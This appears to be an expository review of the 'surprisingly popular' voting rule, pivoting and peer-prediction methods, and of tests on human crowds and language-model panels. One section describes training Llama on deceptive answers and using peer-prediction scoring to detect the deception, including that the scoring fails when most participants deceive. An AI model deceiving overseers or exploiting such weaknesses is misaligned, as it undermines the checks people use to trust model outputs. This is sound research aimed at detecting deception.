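The condition on predictions can fail too. If people find the task too hard and predict a 50–50 split, the rule picks whichever answer got more than half the votes, just as a majority vote would. The condition also fails if the knowledgeable minority doesn't realise that it is a minority. Suppose two thirds vote yes on Philadelphia and predict that 90% will vote yes, while the people who know about Harrisburg assume that almost everyone else does and predict 15%. The average prediction is 65%, just below the actual 67%, so the rule wrongly picks yes.

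### More than two answers

With three or more options, several answers can exceed their predictions at once, so the simple comparison no longer identifies a single winner. Prelec and colleagues replace it with a score for each answer k:

V(k) = v(k) × Σ p(i | k) / p(k | i), summed over all answers i

Here v(k) is the share of votes for k, p(i | k) is the share that k's voters predict for answer i, and p(k | i) is the share that i's voters predict for k. An answer scores high when its voters expect many people to choose other answers, while the people who choose those answers expect almost no one to choose it.

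On the Philadelphia question, "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + (1/7) / (5/7)) = 0.8 and "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + (5/7) / (1/7)) = 2. On the Columbia question, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0.5. Each score is proportional to the probability that the group gave to the true answer, so the highest score identifies the group that would be least surprised by the truth, even when the truth is unknown. For Philadelphia, people who voted "no" gave the true answer a probability of 5/6 and people who voted "yes" gave it 1/3, the same ratio as 2 to 0.8.

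This also requires assuming that the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Prelec and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Suppose A is correct. A's voters give it a 40% probability, while B's voters give A 45% and B 55%. B's voters are the group least surprised by A, so the method wrongly picks their answer, B. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* notes that without such stronger assumptions, the original rule is guaranteed to work only when there are two possible worlds.

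Asking people to predict the share of every answer also becomes impractical as the options multiply, since even four items can be ranked in 24 ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) asked 720 online workers to compare four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. Some workers also predicted the most common first choice or the most common ranking. The study then applied the two-answer rule to each pair of items. Individual votes for the top item were about as accurate as random guessing, but the rule did significantly better. When workers gave full rankings and also predicted the most common ranking, the rule picked the top item more accurately than every standard voting method it was compared with.

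Hosseini and colleagues turned these predictions into percentages using two numerical settings, which they chose by trying values on 15 of their 60 questions with the known answers. The result is therefore less impressive than it would be if the method needed no answers. They describe the other 45 questions as a test set, but according to a footnote, the reported errors average over all 60, which would include the 15 used for fitting.

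### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the two-answer rule on 490 items:

- Three groups, with 51, 32 and 33 members, judged 50 statements about American state capitals.
- 39 online workers judged 80 trivia statements.
- 25 dermatologists classified 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant.
- Art professionals and students each judged whether 90 artworks were worth more than $30,000.

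Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items where respondents had also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule did best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote. These statements were close to ideal for it because each named the state's largest city as the capital. Anyone relying on a city's size would always say yes, and a person who knew the real capital could easily guess that others would make this mistake.

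On trivia, the rule made only 14% fewer errors than the majority, although it had plenty of room to improve. The researchers had picked the 80 statements using two pilot surveys in which the majority was wrong on about half of them. If the majority did as badly in the main test, a 14% reduction would be five or six fewer errors. Prelec and colleagues attribute the small gain to the predictions, which averaged between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% in the other studies. When predictions are this close to an even split, the rule mostly agrees with the majority.

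The artworks show how the rule corrects for shared knowledge. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so when in doubt they guess low. Guessing low is sensible for each person, but a vote counts the same knowledge once per voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, while the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

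### Tests on forecasts

Later studies tested the rule on future events, whose outcomes nobody could know. Lee and colleagues used all 256 regular-season games of American professional football in 2017–18. Each week they asked 100 online workers to pick winners and estimate how many others would agree, then used only the answers of those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", 18 people on average. The rule got 170 games right, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same people. Lee and colleagues had first reported 174 for the rule and 172.5 for the majority (a tied vote counts as half), but their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the rule's score after they found a coding error.

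In the corrected results, exactly one of the two methods picked the right winner in 80 games. The rule was right in 41 of them and the majority in 39, counting the majority's tied votes as failures. So when the rule departed from the majority, it did about as well as a coin toss. In one game, 22% of respondents picked the Cleveland Browns, but the average prediction was 20%, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost. Only 12 to 33 people took part each week, so one person's vote was worth three to eight percentage points, and a two-point gap was too small to be meaningful. The predictions were also poor, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between the agreement people expected and the agreement they got.

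Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three tests with preregistered analysis plans, on football, the 2018 American elections and basketball. They used knowledge quizzes to identify experts in the first two. The basketball respondents came mostly from online fan and betting forums and were already knowledgeable.

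| Events | Respondents | Majority right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 football games (Lee and colleagues, corrected) | Self-rated experts | 172.5 | 170 |
| 216 football games | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| 216 football games | Best fifth on a quiz | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 election races | All respondents | 87 | 88 |
| 110 election races | Self-rated experts | 85 | 79 |
| 110 election races | Best on a quiz | 87.5 | 91 |
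| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans and bettors | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule did worse than the majority among the students as a whole and in both groups of self-rated experts, but slightly better among people who had shown that they knew the subject. Across the two quiz-selected groups and the basketball sample, the rule got 12.5 more events right out of 791, which is about 5% fewer errors than the majority made. The results for these groups all favor the rule, but Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive, and they departed from their registered plan in the basketball study. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three of the researchers' tests.

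A single disappointing test doesn't refute the rule. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 30 ideal respondents answering 50 questions, the rule's advantage over majority voting was statistically significant in only 392 of 1,000 runs. But the forecasting tests were mostly larger than that, and their results have a plausible explanation. Football fans mostly share the same public information, and none of them has a decisive fact comparable to knowing about Harrisburg. The vote would therefore look similar whichever team was going to win, and small errors in people's predictions of others' answers can easily outweigh the difference.

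### Estimates instead of votes

Predictions about others can also correct numerical estimates. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, asked people for their own best estimate and for the average estimate that others would give. Their method, called pivoting, tries to separate shared information from private information. Its simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the size of the gap between them:

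pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

If people estimate a cost at $60 million on average but expect others to say $50 million, the pivoted estimate adds the $10 million gap to the average, giving $70 million. This assumes that people expect others' estimates to stay closer to what everybody knows. The gap then indicates what private information adds, and a simple average gives that information too little weight.

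Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use the same two answers to weight people instead. Someone whose own estimate is far from the prediction for others gets more weight, since that person presumably has unusual information. Applying both methods to the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, with each respondent stating a probability of yes and predicting the crowd's average probability, gives:

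| Probability of yes | Philadelphia (true answer no) | Columbia (true answer yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 50% | 50% |
| Average prediction of that average | 57% | 37.5% |
| Minimal pivoting | 43% | 62.5% |
| Weighting by distance | 31% | 57% |

The simple average can't separate the two questions, as the theorem implies, while both corrections move it to the right side of 50%.

Martinie and colleagues tested these methods on 500 true-or-false science statements from school worksheets, with 459 online workers judging 100 statements each. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their weighted forecast, which they also pushed towards 0 or 1 to counter underconfidence, scored 6.6 points more than the simple average and 4.2 more than minimal pivoting. When they made the same adjustment to the other two methods, the weighted forecast still led by 6.2 and 3.4 points respectively. It did not lead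 on the easiest statements, where most people already know the answer and there are few hidden experts.

Palley and Soll also reported gains over the simple average in several studies, including cost estimates and sports predictions. In an experiment where people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads, they found that minimal pivoting helped most when the true figure was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. Minimal pivoting is deliberately cautious because the best correction depends on how much information people share, which the user usually doesn't know. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a more aggressive correction.

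### Paying for honest answers

All these methods assume that people report what they believe. Peer prediction addresses a different problem, which is how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Its scoring methods compare each person's report with other people's, without using the right answer.

Paying people for agreeing doesn't work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of someone who recognises an animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx. If the reward depends on matching another person's label, "lynx" is the safer report, so the more specific knowledge is lost. Peer prediction instead bases rewards on a model of how people's beliefs are related, so that an honest report earns the most on average if everyone else is honest too. The original version requires the organiser to know the respondents' shared prior.

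Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that requirement by asking respondents to predict each other's answers. A respondent who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(z_j / x_j), summed over all answers j

The terms are:

- x_k is the actual share of respondents who gave answer k.
- y_k is the average share that respondents predicted for k. It is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions.
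- ln(x_k / y_k) is the information score. It is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if it is less common.
- z_j is the share that this respondent predicted for answer j.
- The sum is the prediction score. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. *Whose data can we trust* describes it as the relative entropy between predictions and outcomes, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
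- α is a positive number that sets how much the prediction score counts.

On the Philadelphia question, 67% vote yes, and the geometric mean of the predictions is 81% for yes and 18% for no. Yes voters get an information score of ln(0.667 / 0.807) = −0.19, and no voters get ln(0.333 / 0.180) = 0.62. Yes voters predict a yes share of 86%, which gives them a prediction score of −0.11. No voters predict 71%, close to the actual 67%, and get −0.01. With α = 1, the totals are −0.31 for yes voters and 0.61 for no voters.

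The people who were wrong lose, but they had no reason to lie. When they answer, yes voters don't know which world is actual and consider yes more likely. The average information scores that each group can expect, given its own beliefs, are:

| | Expected score for reporting yes | Expected score for reporting no |
|---|---|---|
| Person who believes yes | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Person who believes no | −0.14 | 0.32 |

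Both do best by reporting what they believe, so the truth serum elicits honest reports, even though two thirds of them are false. The surprisingly popular rule is a separate step, meant to find the true answer. Hosseini and colleagues also distinguish a payment scheme for honest votes and predictions from a method for extracting the truth from them. The two can work together. On a controversial topic, someone might predict a dishonestly low share for a favoured answer to make it look surprisingly popular, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum to discourage this.

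Peer prediction schemes can also have stable outcomes in which people report dishonestly. For example, if all reviewers of academic papers agree to reject everything, a scheme may pay them at least as much as it would for honest reviews. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer prediction game many times. The workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while a control group on a fixed wage was more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, which favoured the fixed wage.

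Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such mechanisms and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers earn the most but don't explain the score, so the experiments mainly test whether people respond to that statement. People do respond to it. In one study by Weaver and Prelec, participants said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical and 47% when they had heard the statement, while a group that really had to donate gave 44%. In another of their experiments, participants didn't hear the statement and only saw their scores after each question. They became less likely to claim that they recognised made-up names, which is some evidence that the scoring itself can work.

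## Do predictions of others' answers help a group of language models?

Published tests have not shown that the surprisingly popular rule reliably beats a majority vote among language models. The rule needs respondents who have different evidence and who predict each other's answers to the specific question being asked. Most of the tests lacked one or both of these conditions, so they are only weak evidence against the rule. Peer prediction has done better at detecting models that researchers told to deceive, but it can reward a mistake that most of the models share.

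### Five models and five voting rules

Besides measuring shared errors, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested several ways of combining answers. They used five open models, ranging from Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 235 billion. The models answered four sets of two-option questions. Three sets had 100 questions each. The BoolQ questions are about facts, the Com2Sense questions are about whether an everyday scenario makes sense, and the Predict-the-Future questions are about events after the models' training data ended. The fourth set had 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult, expert-written questions.

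Each model answered every question 25 times at temperature 1, and again at 0.7. It gave an answer and its confidence in one prompt, and predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes in another. The researchers compared the majority vote with four other rules: taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting them by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. They applied each rule to one model's 25 answers and to the pooled 125 answers of all five models.

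No rule consistently beat a single answer. This table averages the accuracies of the individual models at temperature 1 (four models on Com2Sense, five on the other sets):

| Questions | Single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% | 19.3% |

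The rule's gain over the majority on Com2Sense is hard to trust. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right in 62.5% of its single answers, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9% of the questions. For both to be true, at least about 39% of the samples must have been right on the average question that the majority got wrong. Many votes would then have been close, and changing the temperature should have reversed many of them, but it reversed only 1.5% of the majority answers on this set. An error in the scoring, or in how the program read the replies, seems more likely.

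The rule also had little chance to differ from the majority when the crowd was a single model. Suppose a model answers yes in 24 of 25 samples and predicts that 80% of language models will say yes. The actual share is 96%, so yes is surprisingly popular and the rule agrees with the majority. It would choose no only if the predictions averaged more than 96%. One reason is that the prompt asked about language models in general, while the votes came from one model. The program also recorded 50% for any prediction it couldn't parse, which favours the majority answer.

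Pooling the models makes the prompt fit the crowd better, but 125 votes from five models that mostly repeat themselves carry little more information than five votes. The rule compares only two averages, so it can still be applied when votes and predictions are collected separately. But the experiment then cannot show whether the samples that voted correctly also expected to be outvoted, which is the pattern the rule relies on.

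The forecasting results provide little evidence for or against the rule, because every method scored close to 50%. If the models have no information about an outcome, no way of counting their votes can predict it better than chance.

### Questions that models had already failed

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that the rule did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, with an accuracy of 5.7% where guessing would give 50%. When they reversed the rule to pick the answer that is less popular than predicted, it was right 80% of the time. They conclude that the original signal tends to indicate the wrong answer on this set.

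How the questions were chosen explains much of this. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The yes-or-no questions that remained were therefore ones those models got wrong. Suppose the leading models get 40% of the proposed questions wrong, and only those 40% are kept. A new model with the same error rate but independent errors would still get 60% of the kept questions right. If it repeats the leading models' mistake on 80% of them, it gets 20% right. Accuracy far below chance therefore requires both selecting questions that leading models got wrong and a new model that shares their errors. The result is good evidence that models share errors, but it doesn't show that predictions would mislead on questions chosen in some other way.

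The filter is also more likely to keep questions with faulty answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues used two stages of expert review and a public review after release, which should have removed some of these questions.

When there are two options, the reversed rule is right exactly when the original is wrong, so its 80% accuracy only means that the original rule was right on 7 of 35 questions. If the 5.7% is the accuracy of the pooled majority, as it probably is, reversing the majority vote would work even better, with 94% accuracy. But using either reversal requires knowing beforehand that models tend to get the questions wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues offer the reversed rule only as a diagnostic.

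Their paper also contradicts itself on this set. In an appendix, they write that the models do have an expert minority and that the rule "yields large gains". The main text says the opposite, and the results for individual models support the main text. Converted to whole questions, those results are 34 right answers out of 175 for the rule and 33 for the majority. The appendix may mean the pooled crowd, where the rule may have raised the number of right answers from two to seven, but it would still have been wrong on 28 of 35 questions. With so few questions, each one changes a score by almost three percentage points, and the uncertainty range around a typical score runs from about 11% to 40%.

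### Predicting the vote and knowing the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predicted the vote much better than they judged the truth. Predicted vote shares correlated strongly with actual ones, but stated confidence correlated only weakly with being right. They describe predicting others' answers and verifying the truth as separate capabilities.

However, shared errors are enough to make the vote easier to predict than the truth, even if models have no special talent for predicting others. Suppose any two models give the same answer 90% of the time, and each is right 70% of the time. A model that expects the others to answer as it does will be right about another model's answer 90% of the time but about the truth only 70% of the time.

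Accurate predictions also don't help the surprisingly popular rule, which works only when predictions underestimate the vote for the correct answer, as they did on the Philadelphia question. A group of models could predict its own votes correctly, and then no answer would be more popular than predicted, so the rule could not choose one.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted consensus as a warning instead, for example to decide when to look something up. That might help on difficult questions, but models also predict consensus on easy questions that they all get right, so the warning would need to be combined with some other sign that a question is difficult.

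### Agreement rates in place of predictions

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's answer from the other models' answers instead of asking models for predictions. It first measures how often each pair of models gives the same answer across a dataset. If two models agree on 85% of two-option questions and one of them answers A, the method assigns a probability of 0.85 to the other answering A. It averages these probabilities over the other models to get each model's expected vote, then adds up the expected votes for each option. Its version of the surprisingly popular rule picks the option whose actual votes exceed its expected votes by the most.

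They also propose an inverse rule, which still looks for an option with more votes than expected but calculates the expected votes as if each of the other models had given a different answer from the one it gave. This is not the same as the reversed rule from the previous test.

A four-model example shows the effect. Models 1 and 2 are always right, and models 3 and 4 guess between two options. In a quarter of cases, both guessers are wrong and the vote splits two against two:

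1. Models 1 and 2 always agree with each other, and every other pair agrees half the time.
2. Given the actual answers, the expected vote for the right option is 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 2.33. The option received only 2 votes, so the surprisingly popular rule rejects it.
3. With the other models' answers switched, the expected vote is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 1.67. The 2 votes exceed that, so the inverse rule picks the right option.

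The inverse rule is right 100% of the time, majority vote (with ties broken at random) 87.5%, and the surprisingly popular rule 75%. The surprisingly popular rule discounts the agreement between models 1 and 2 because they always agree, while the inverse rule counts their constant agreement as a sign that they are reliable.

Ai and colleagues prove that this order holds on average for any number of models, if each is at least as accurate as guessing and their answers are independent once the truth is fixed. The theorem compares margins. For the majority, the margin is the number of votes for the correct option minus an equal share of the votes. For the other two rules, it is the number of votes minus the expected number. With N models, K options and accuracies x, the majority's average margin exceeds that of the surprisingly popular rule by

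Σ (Kxᵢ − 1)(Kxⱼ − 1)² / ((N − 1)K(K − 1)²), summed over all ordered pairs of different models i and j

The inverse rule leads the majority by the same amount divided by K − 1. In the example, the average margins are 1.33, 1 and 0.67 votes.

A larger average margin doesn't guarantee more right answers. Ai and colleagues also prove that majority voting is the best possible method when all the models are equally accurate and independent given the truth. The inverse rule then can't be more accurate than majority voting, although by the theorem its average margin is still larger if the models do better than guessing.

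A further method estimates each model's accuracy from the agreement rates and weights its vote by

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

On four-option questions, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 3.30 and a model with 60% accuracy gets 1.50, so the stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones.

### Small gains, mostly from ties

The main experiment used four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4) and three datasets. MMLU contains exam questions with four options. In UltraFeedback, the task is to choose the better of two responses. In the third dataset, from the Indian health charity ARMMAN, the task is to predict whether a mother will listen to a recorded health message.

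| Dataset | Estimated weights | Inverse rule | Majority | Surprisingly popular | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 91.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.7% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| ARMMAN | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

The weights and the inverse rule beat majority voting on all three datasets, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance. On MMLU, the best single model did better than any combination, but a user without labelled answers would not know which model that was.

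Ai and colleagues also built a hard subset of MMLU, with 13,886 questions on which at least two models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting got 17.2% of these right, the inverse rule 18.7% and the estimated weights 24.8%. The gain probably comes from breaking ties. If two of four models choose the same wrong option, the right option can have at most two votes. Majority voting can therefore be right only in a two-against-two tie, and then only half the time, so about 34% of the subset must have been ties. If the other methods changed only tied votes, the estimated weights broke 72% of ties correctly and the inverse rule 54%. Neither method would then have corrected any answers in the remaining 66% of the subset, where more models chose the wrong option than the right one.

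Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison with 16 panels, choosing either the stronger or the weaker model from each of the four families. The surprisingly popular rule lost to the majority in all 16 on MMLU but beat it in 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback, contrary to the theorem's ranking. The inverse rule beat the majority in the same 15. Under the paper's assumptions, both rules shouldn't beat the majority on the same panel, because with four models and two options they choose opposite answers in every tie and so cannot both do better than a random tie-break.

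A preference for certain answer positions could explain this. If several models lean towards option A, the expected number of votes for A can exceed two under both rules, which then break ties in favour of B. The paper reports such preferences in its weaker models. On the ARMMAN questions, GPT-3.5 chose A 76% of the time and the smaller Qwen model only 21%. Correcting for this preference is useful, but it is different from finding an informed minority.

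### What average agreement leaves out

The original rule can tell the Philadelphia and Columbia questions apart because people predict different votes for them. Rules based on agreement rates cannot do this if the same models vote the same way on both questions. The rates come from the whole dataset, so the expected votes are also the same, and each rule must give the same verdict on both. Shuffling the options makes the questions even harder to tell apart, because it averages away any tendency for models to favor a particular wrong answer on a particular question.

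The assumption of independence given the truth then rules out shared mistakes altogether. A small change to the four-model example shows how much depends on it. Let model 3 always be right, let models 1 and 2 always make the same guess, and let model 4 guess separately. Models 1 and 2 still always agree, and every other pair still agrees half the time. In fact, every combination of answers is exactly as common as before. But the order of the rules is now the opposite:

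| Rule | Models 1 and 2 always right | Models 1 and 2 share every guess, model 3 always right |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse rule | 100% | 50% |
| Majority | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Surprisingly popular | 75% | 75% |

No amount of unlabelled data can show which column applies, because the answers have the same distribution in both. Each model is at least as accurate as guessing in both columns, so only the independence assumption rules out the second column.

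In an appendix, Ai and colleagues relax this assumption by letting questions vary in difficulty. A model of ability β then answers a question of easiness α correctly with probability

e^(αβ) / (K − 1 + e^(αβ))

Neither α nor β can be negative, so this probability never falls below 1/K, and on the hardest possible question every model just guesses. The formula can represent models that are ignorant about the same questions, but not models that share a misconception, which would push accuracy below chance. The researchers attribute the surprisingly popular rule's poor results to language models having less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects. The experiments can't establish this, because average agreement rates would not reveal such a bias on a particular question.

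Independence also fails in practice. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of verifier models that score candidate answers. An older method infers each verifier's accuracy from how the scores vary together, assuming the scores are independent given the truth. It did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE did better by adjusting the scores to reduce the dependence between them. Even so, verifiers that agree because they are right are mathematically indistinguishable from verifiers that agree because they are wrong, so the method assumes that more than half of them are better than chance on the question.

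### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give the job of prediction to a separate model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

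The score is 1.10 if the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and −0.69 if it falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and works on complete written solutions, typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

In theory, if all the models share the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium and has the highest expected reward of any equilibrium. If their priors differ, this holds approximately when the group is large and varied. But as with the Bayesian truth serum, a model that has a misconception reports it honestly.

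The method worked well against deception. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. But peer prediction training had little effect on ordinary Llama models, which suggests that it recovers knowledge a model is concealing but does not correct the model's errors.

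The method can also evaluate models much stronger than the expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters generally scored higher the larger they were. Direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. According to Qiu and colleagues, a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, which increases the difference between a helpful answer and a misleading one. Results were less consistent across individual pairings, with the honest version of a model outscoring its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. The highest figure came from an expert larger than the participants.

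The method can fail when at least half the participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers then scored higher than honest ones. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, giving mixed results only when three of the four participants were deceptive.

A shared mistake could win in the same way. Suppose three models wrongly answer B, one correctly answers A, and there are four options. The expert starts by giving each option a probability of 0.25. After reading an answer, it raises that option's probability to 0.5 and lowers the others to 0.167. Scored against the other three models, each B answer gets ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 1.5, or 0.98, while the A answer gets −3 × ln 1.5, or −1.22. A more capable expert might predict that when one model correctly answers A, the others will often answer B. But it would have to account for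 that particular mistake, and the method is meant to work with experts that don't.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores correlated with correctness. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but −0.04 and −0.16 with experts of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model judging the answers directly reached 0.24. They argue that such correlations are always low when one variable can only be right or wrong. Having such a variable can lower a correlation, but it can't make a positive one negative.

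Averages over whole subjects looked better in mathematics and physics, where the correlations between score and accuracy were 0.80 and 0.75. But the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. One would expect many learned misconceptions in general knowledge, so the negative correlation there is a serious weakness for detecting consistent errors.

The Bayesian truth serum has a related problem when used as a training reward. Its guarantee of honesty also holds for finite groups that are large enough, but the required size depends on the respondents' prior, which isn't available to the scoring method. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the serum to groups of 64 responses to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

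### Newer models and informed minorities

Some evidence suggests that voting discards useful information from groups of models. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from different companies debated questions from six benchmarks, and a model with the correct answer often lost to two that agreed on a wrong one. The surprisingly popular rule needs such cases to be possible, but it can still fail if the correct model doesn't expect to be outvoted.

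*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 94 questions about events after all of their training data ended. Their average forecast was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions. A simple regression, trained on 160 older questions with known outcomes to weight the models, was right on 57%. The average had a squared error of 0.313, and the regression had 0.241. Always answering 50% would give 0.25, so the regression found some information that averaging had lost, but not much.

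A model's weight was more closely related to how independent its errors were than to how accurate it was. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Setting the weights required known outcomes, and Douven did not ask the models to predict each other's answers. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of events from before its training data ended and 51% of later ones, so questions about older events partly test memory.

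### What a fair test would need

None of these experiments deliberately gave models different evidence about the same question. A fair test could start by doing so. Suppose ten models answer an obscure question. Three have read a document containing the right answer, and seven have read one that makes a wrong answer plausible. All ten know that others may have read something different. If the seven predict that 90% will give the wrong answer and the three predict 75%, the average prediction is 85.5%. Only 70% actually give it, so the wrong answer is less common than predicted and the rule picks the right one. If the rule fails even here, the models' predictions are the problem. If it works here but not with ordinary panels, those panels probably lack an informed minority.

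Each model would need to give its answer and its prediction in the same reply, and the prediction should be about the actual panel, not language models in general. That would show whether models with the right answer predict that they will be outvoted. Repeated samples can make one model's answer and prediction more precise, but they shouldn't count as extra respondents.

The questions should not come from a set that similar models have already failed, and someone should check the answer keys. It would also help to report results separately for questions where the majority is right and questions where only a minority is right, because an overall score can hide a rule that overturns many correct majority answers to recover a few correct minority ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports results this way for a method that compares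 the models' reasoning. On GSM8K, the method kept 97% of the correct majority answers and got 65% of the questions right where only a minority was correct. For panels with an even number of models, the comparison should include a majority vote that breaks ties in favour of the stronger models, since much of Ai and colleagues' gain may come from ties.

The test would also have to be much larger than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' 335 questions, because only questions where the rule and the majority disagree can show which is better. If the rule is right in 60% of those disagreements, the test would need about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two disagree on one question in ten, that means about 2,000 questions in total.

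## Can one model's predictions of its own answers expose its errors?

A user with only one model can imitate a crowd by sampling it many times and asking it to predict how often each answer will appear. This supplies the actual and predicted shares that the surprisingly popular rule compares. However, the samples all draw on the same evidence, so a gap between the two shares mainly measures how badly the model predicts its own answers. There is no general reason for this error to depend on whether the model's answer is true.

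### What the gap measures

In a human crowd, a person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania has evidence that others lack. Samples from one model with one prompt come from the same weights and the same text and differ only because of random token sampling, so a sample that gives a different answer isn't based on any extra evidence.

Suppose 92% of a model's samples answer yes. If the model forecasts exactly 92%, neither answer is more popular than predicted, and the rule can't choose between them. If it forecasts 97%, yes is less popular than predicted, so the rule picks no. If it forecasts 85%, the rule picks yes. A model might forecast 97% because it overestimates its own consistency, or 85% because it tends to hedge. It could have either habit both on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong.

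The rule can still choose at random even when the forecast is exact. With 25 samples from this model, the observed share of yes answers is above 92% in about 39% of runs, exactly 92% in 28%, and below 92% in 32%.

When the majority is usually right, gaps between forecast and actual shares lower accuracy if they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the majority is right on 900 of 1,000 two-option questions. If the model overestimates the majority answer's share on 30% of questions, whether or not that answer is right, the rule overturns 270 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 66%. The rule improves on the majority only if the model overestimates the majority's share at more than nine times the rate when the majority is wrong as when it is right.

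The rule can't overturn an answer that appears in every sample, just as it can't overturn the answer of a unanimous human crowd. At best, it could correct errors that appear in nearly all samples.

The method could still work if copies of one model had different evidence, either because each read a different document or because their reasoning brought up different facts. But if a model recalls Harrisburg in only 20% of its reasoning samples, for example, it must also predict in those samples that most of the others won't recall it. The method then depends on how well the model can predict its own lapses in recall.

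### How well models predict themselves

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give. They drew 50 samples per question from 16 models and asked each model to summarize all its possible answers and how likely each was. A second model then tried to fill in missing words in fresh answers, using either the summary or the samples. They rated a summary higher when the guesses based on it were closer to those based on the samples.

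Summaries written in a single pass were not consistently better than the model's greedy answer. Neither reasoning about the possibilities first nor using models trained to reason helped. With Qwen2.5-72B, the summary listed several answers on 36% of questions even though the samples contained only one. If forecasts had this fault, a repeated answer would look more popular than predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule would confirm it.

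Only sampling 10 or 20 answers first and having the model summarise them produced an accurate forecast. But this method measures the actual shares, so it removes the gap between predicted and actual shares that the rule needs.

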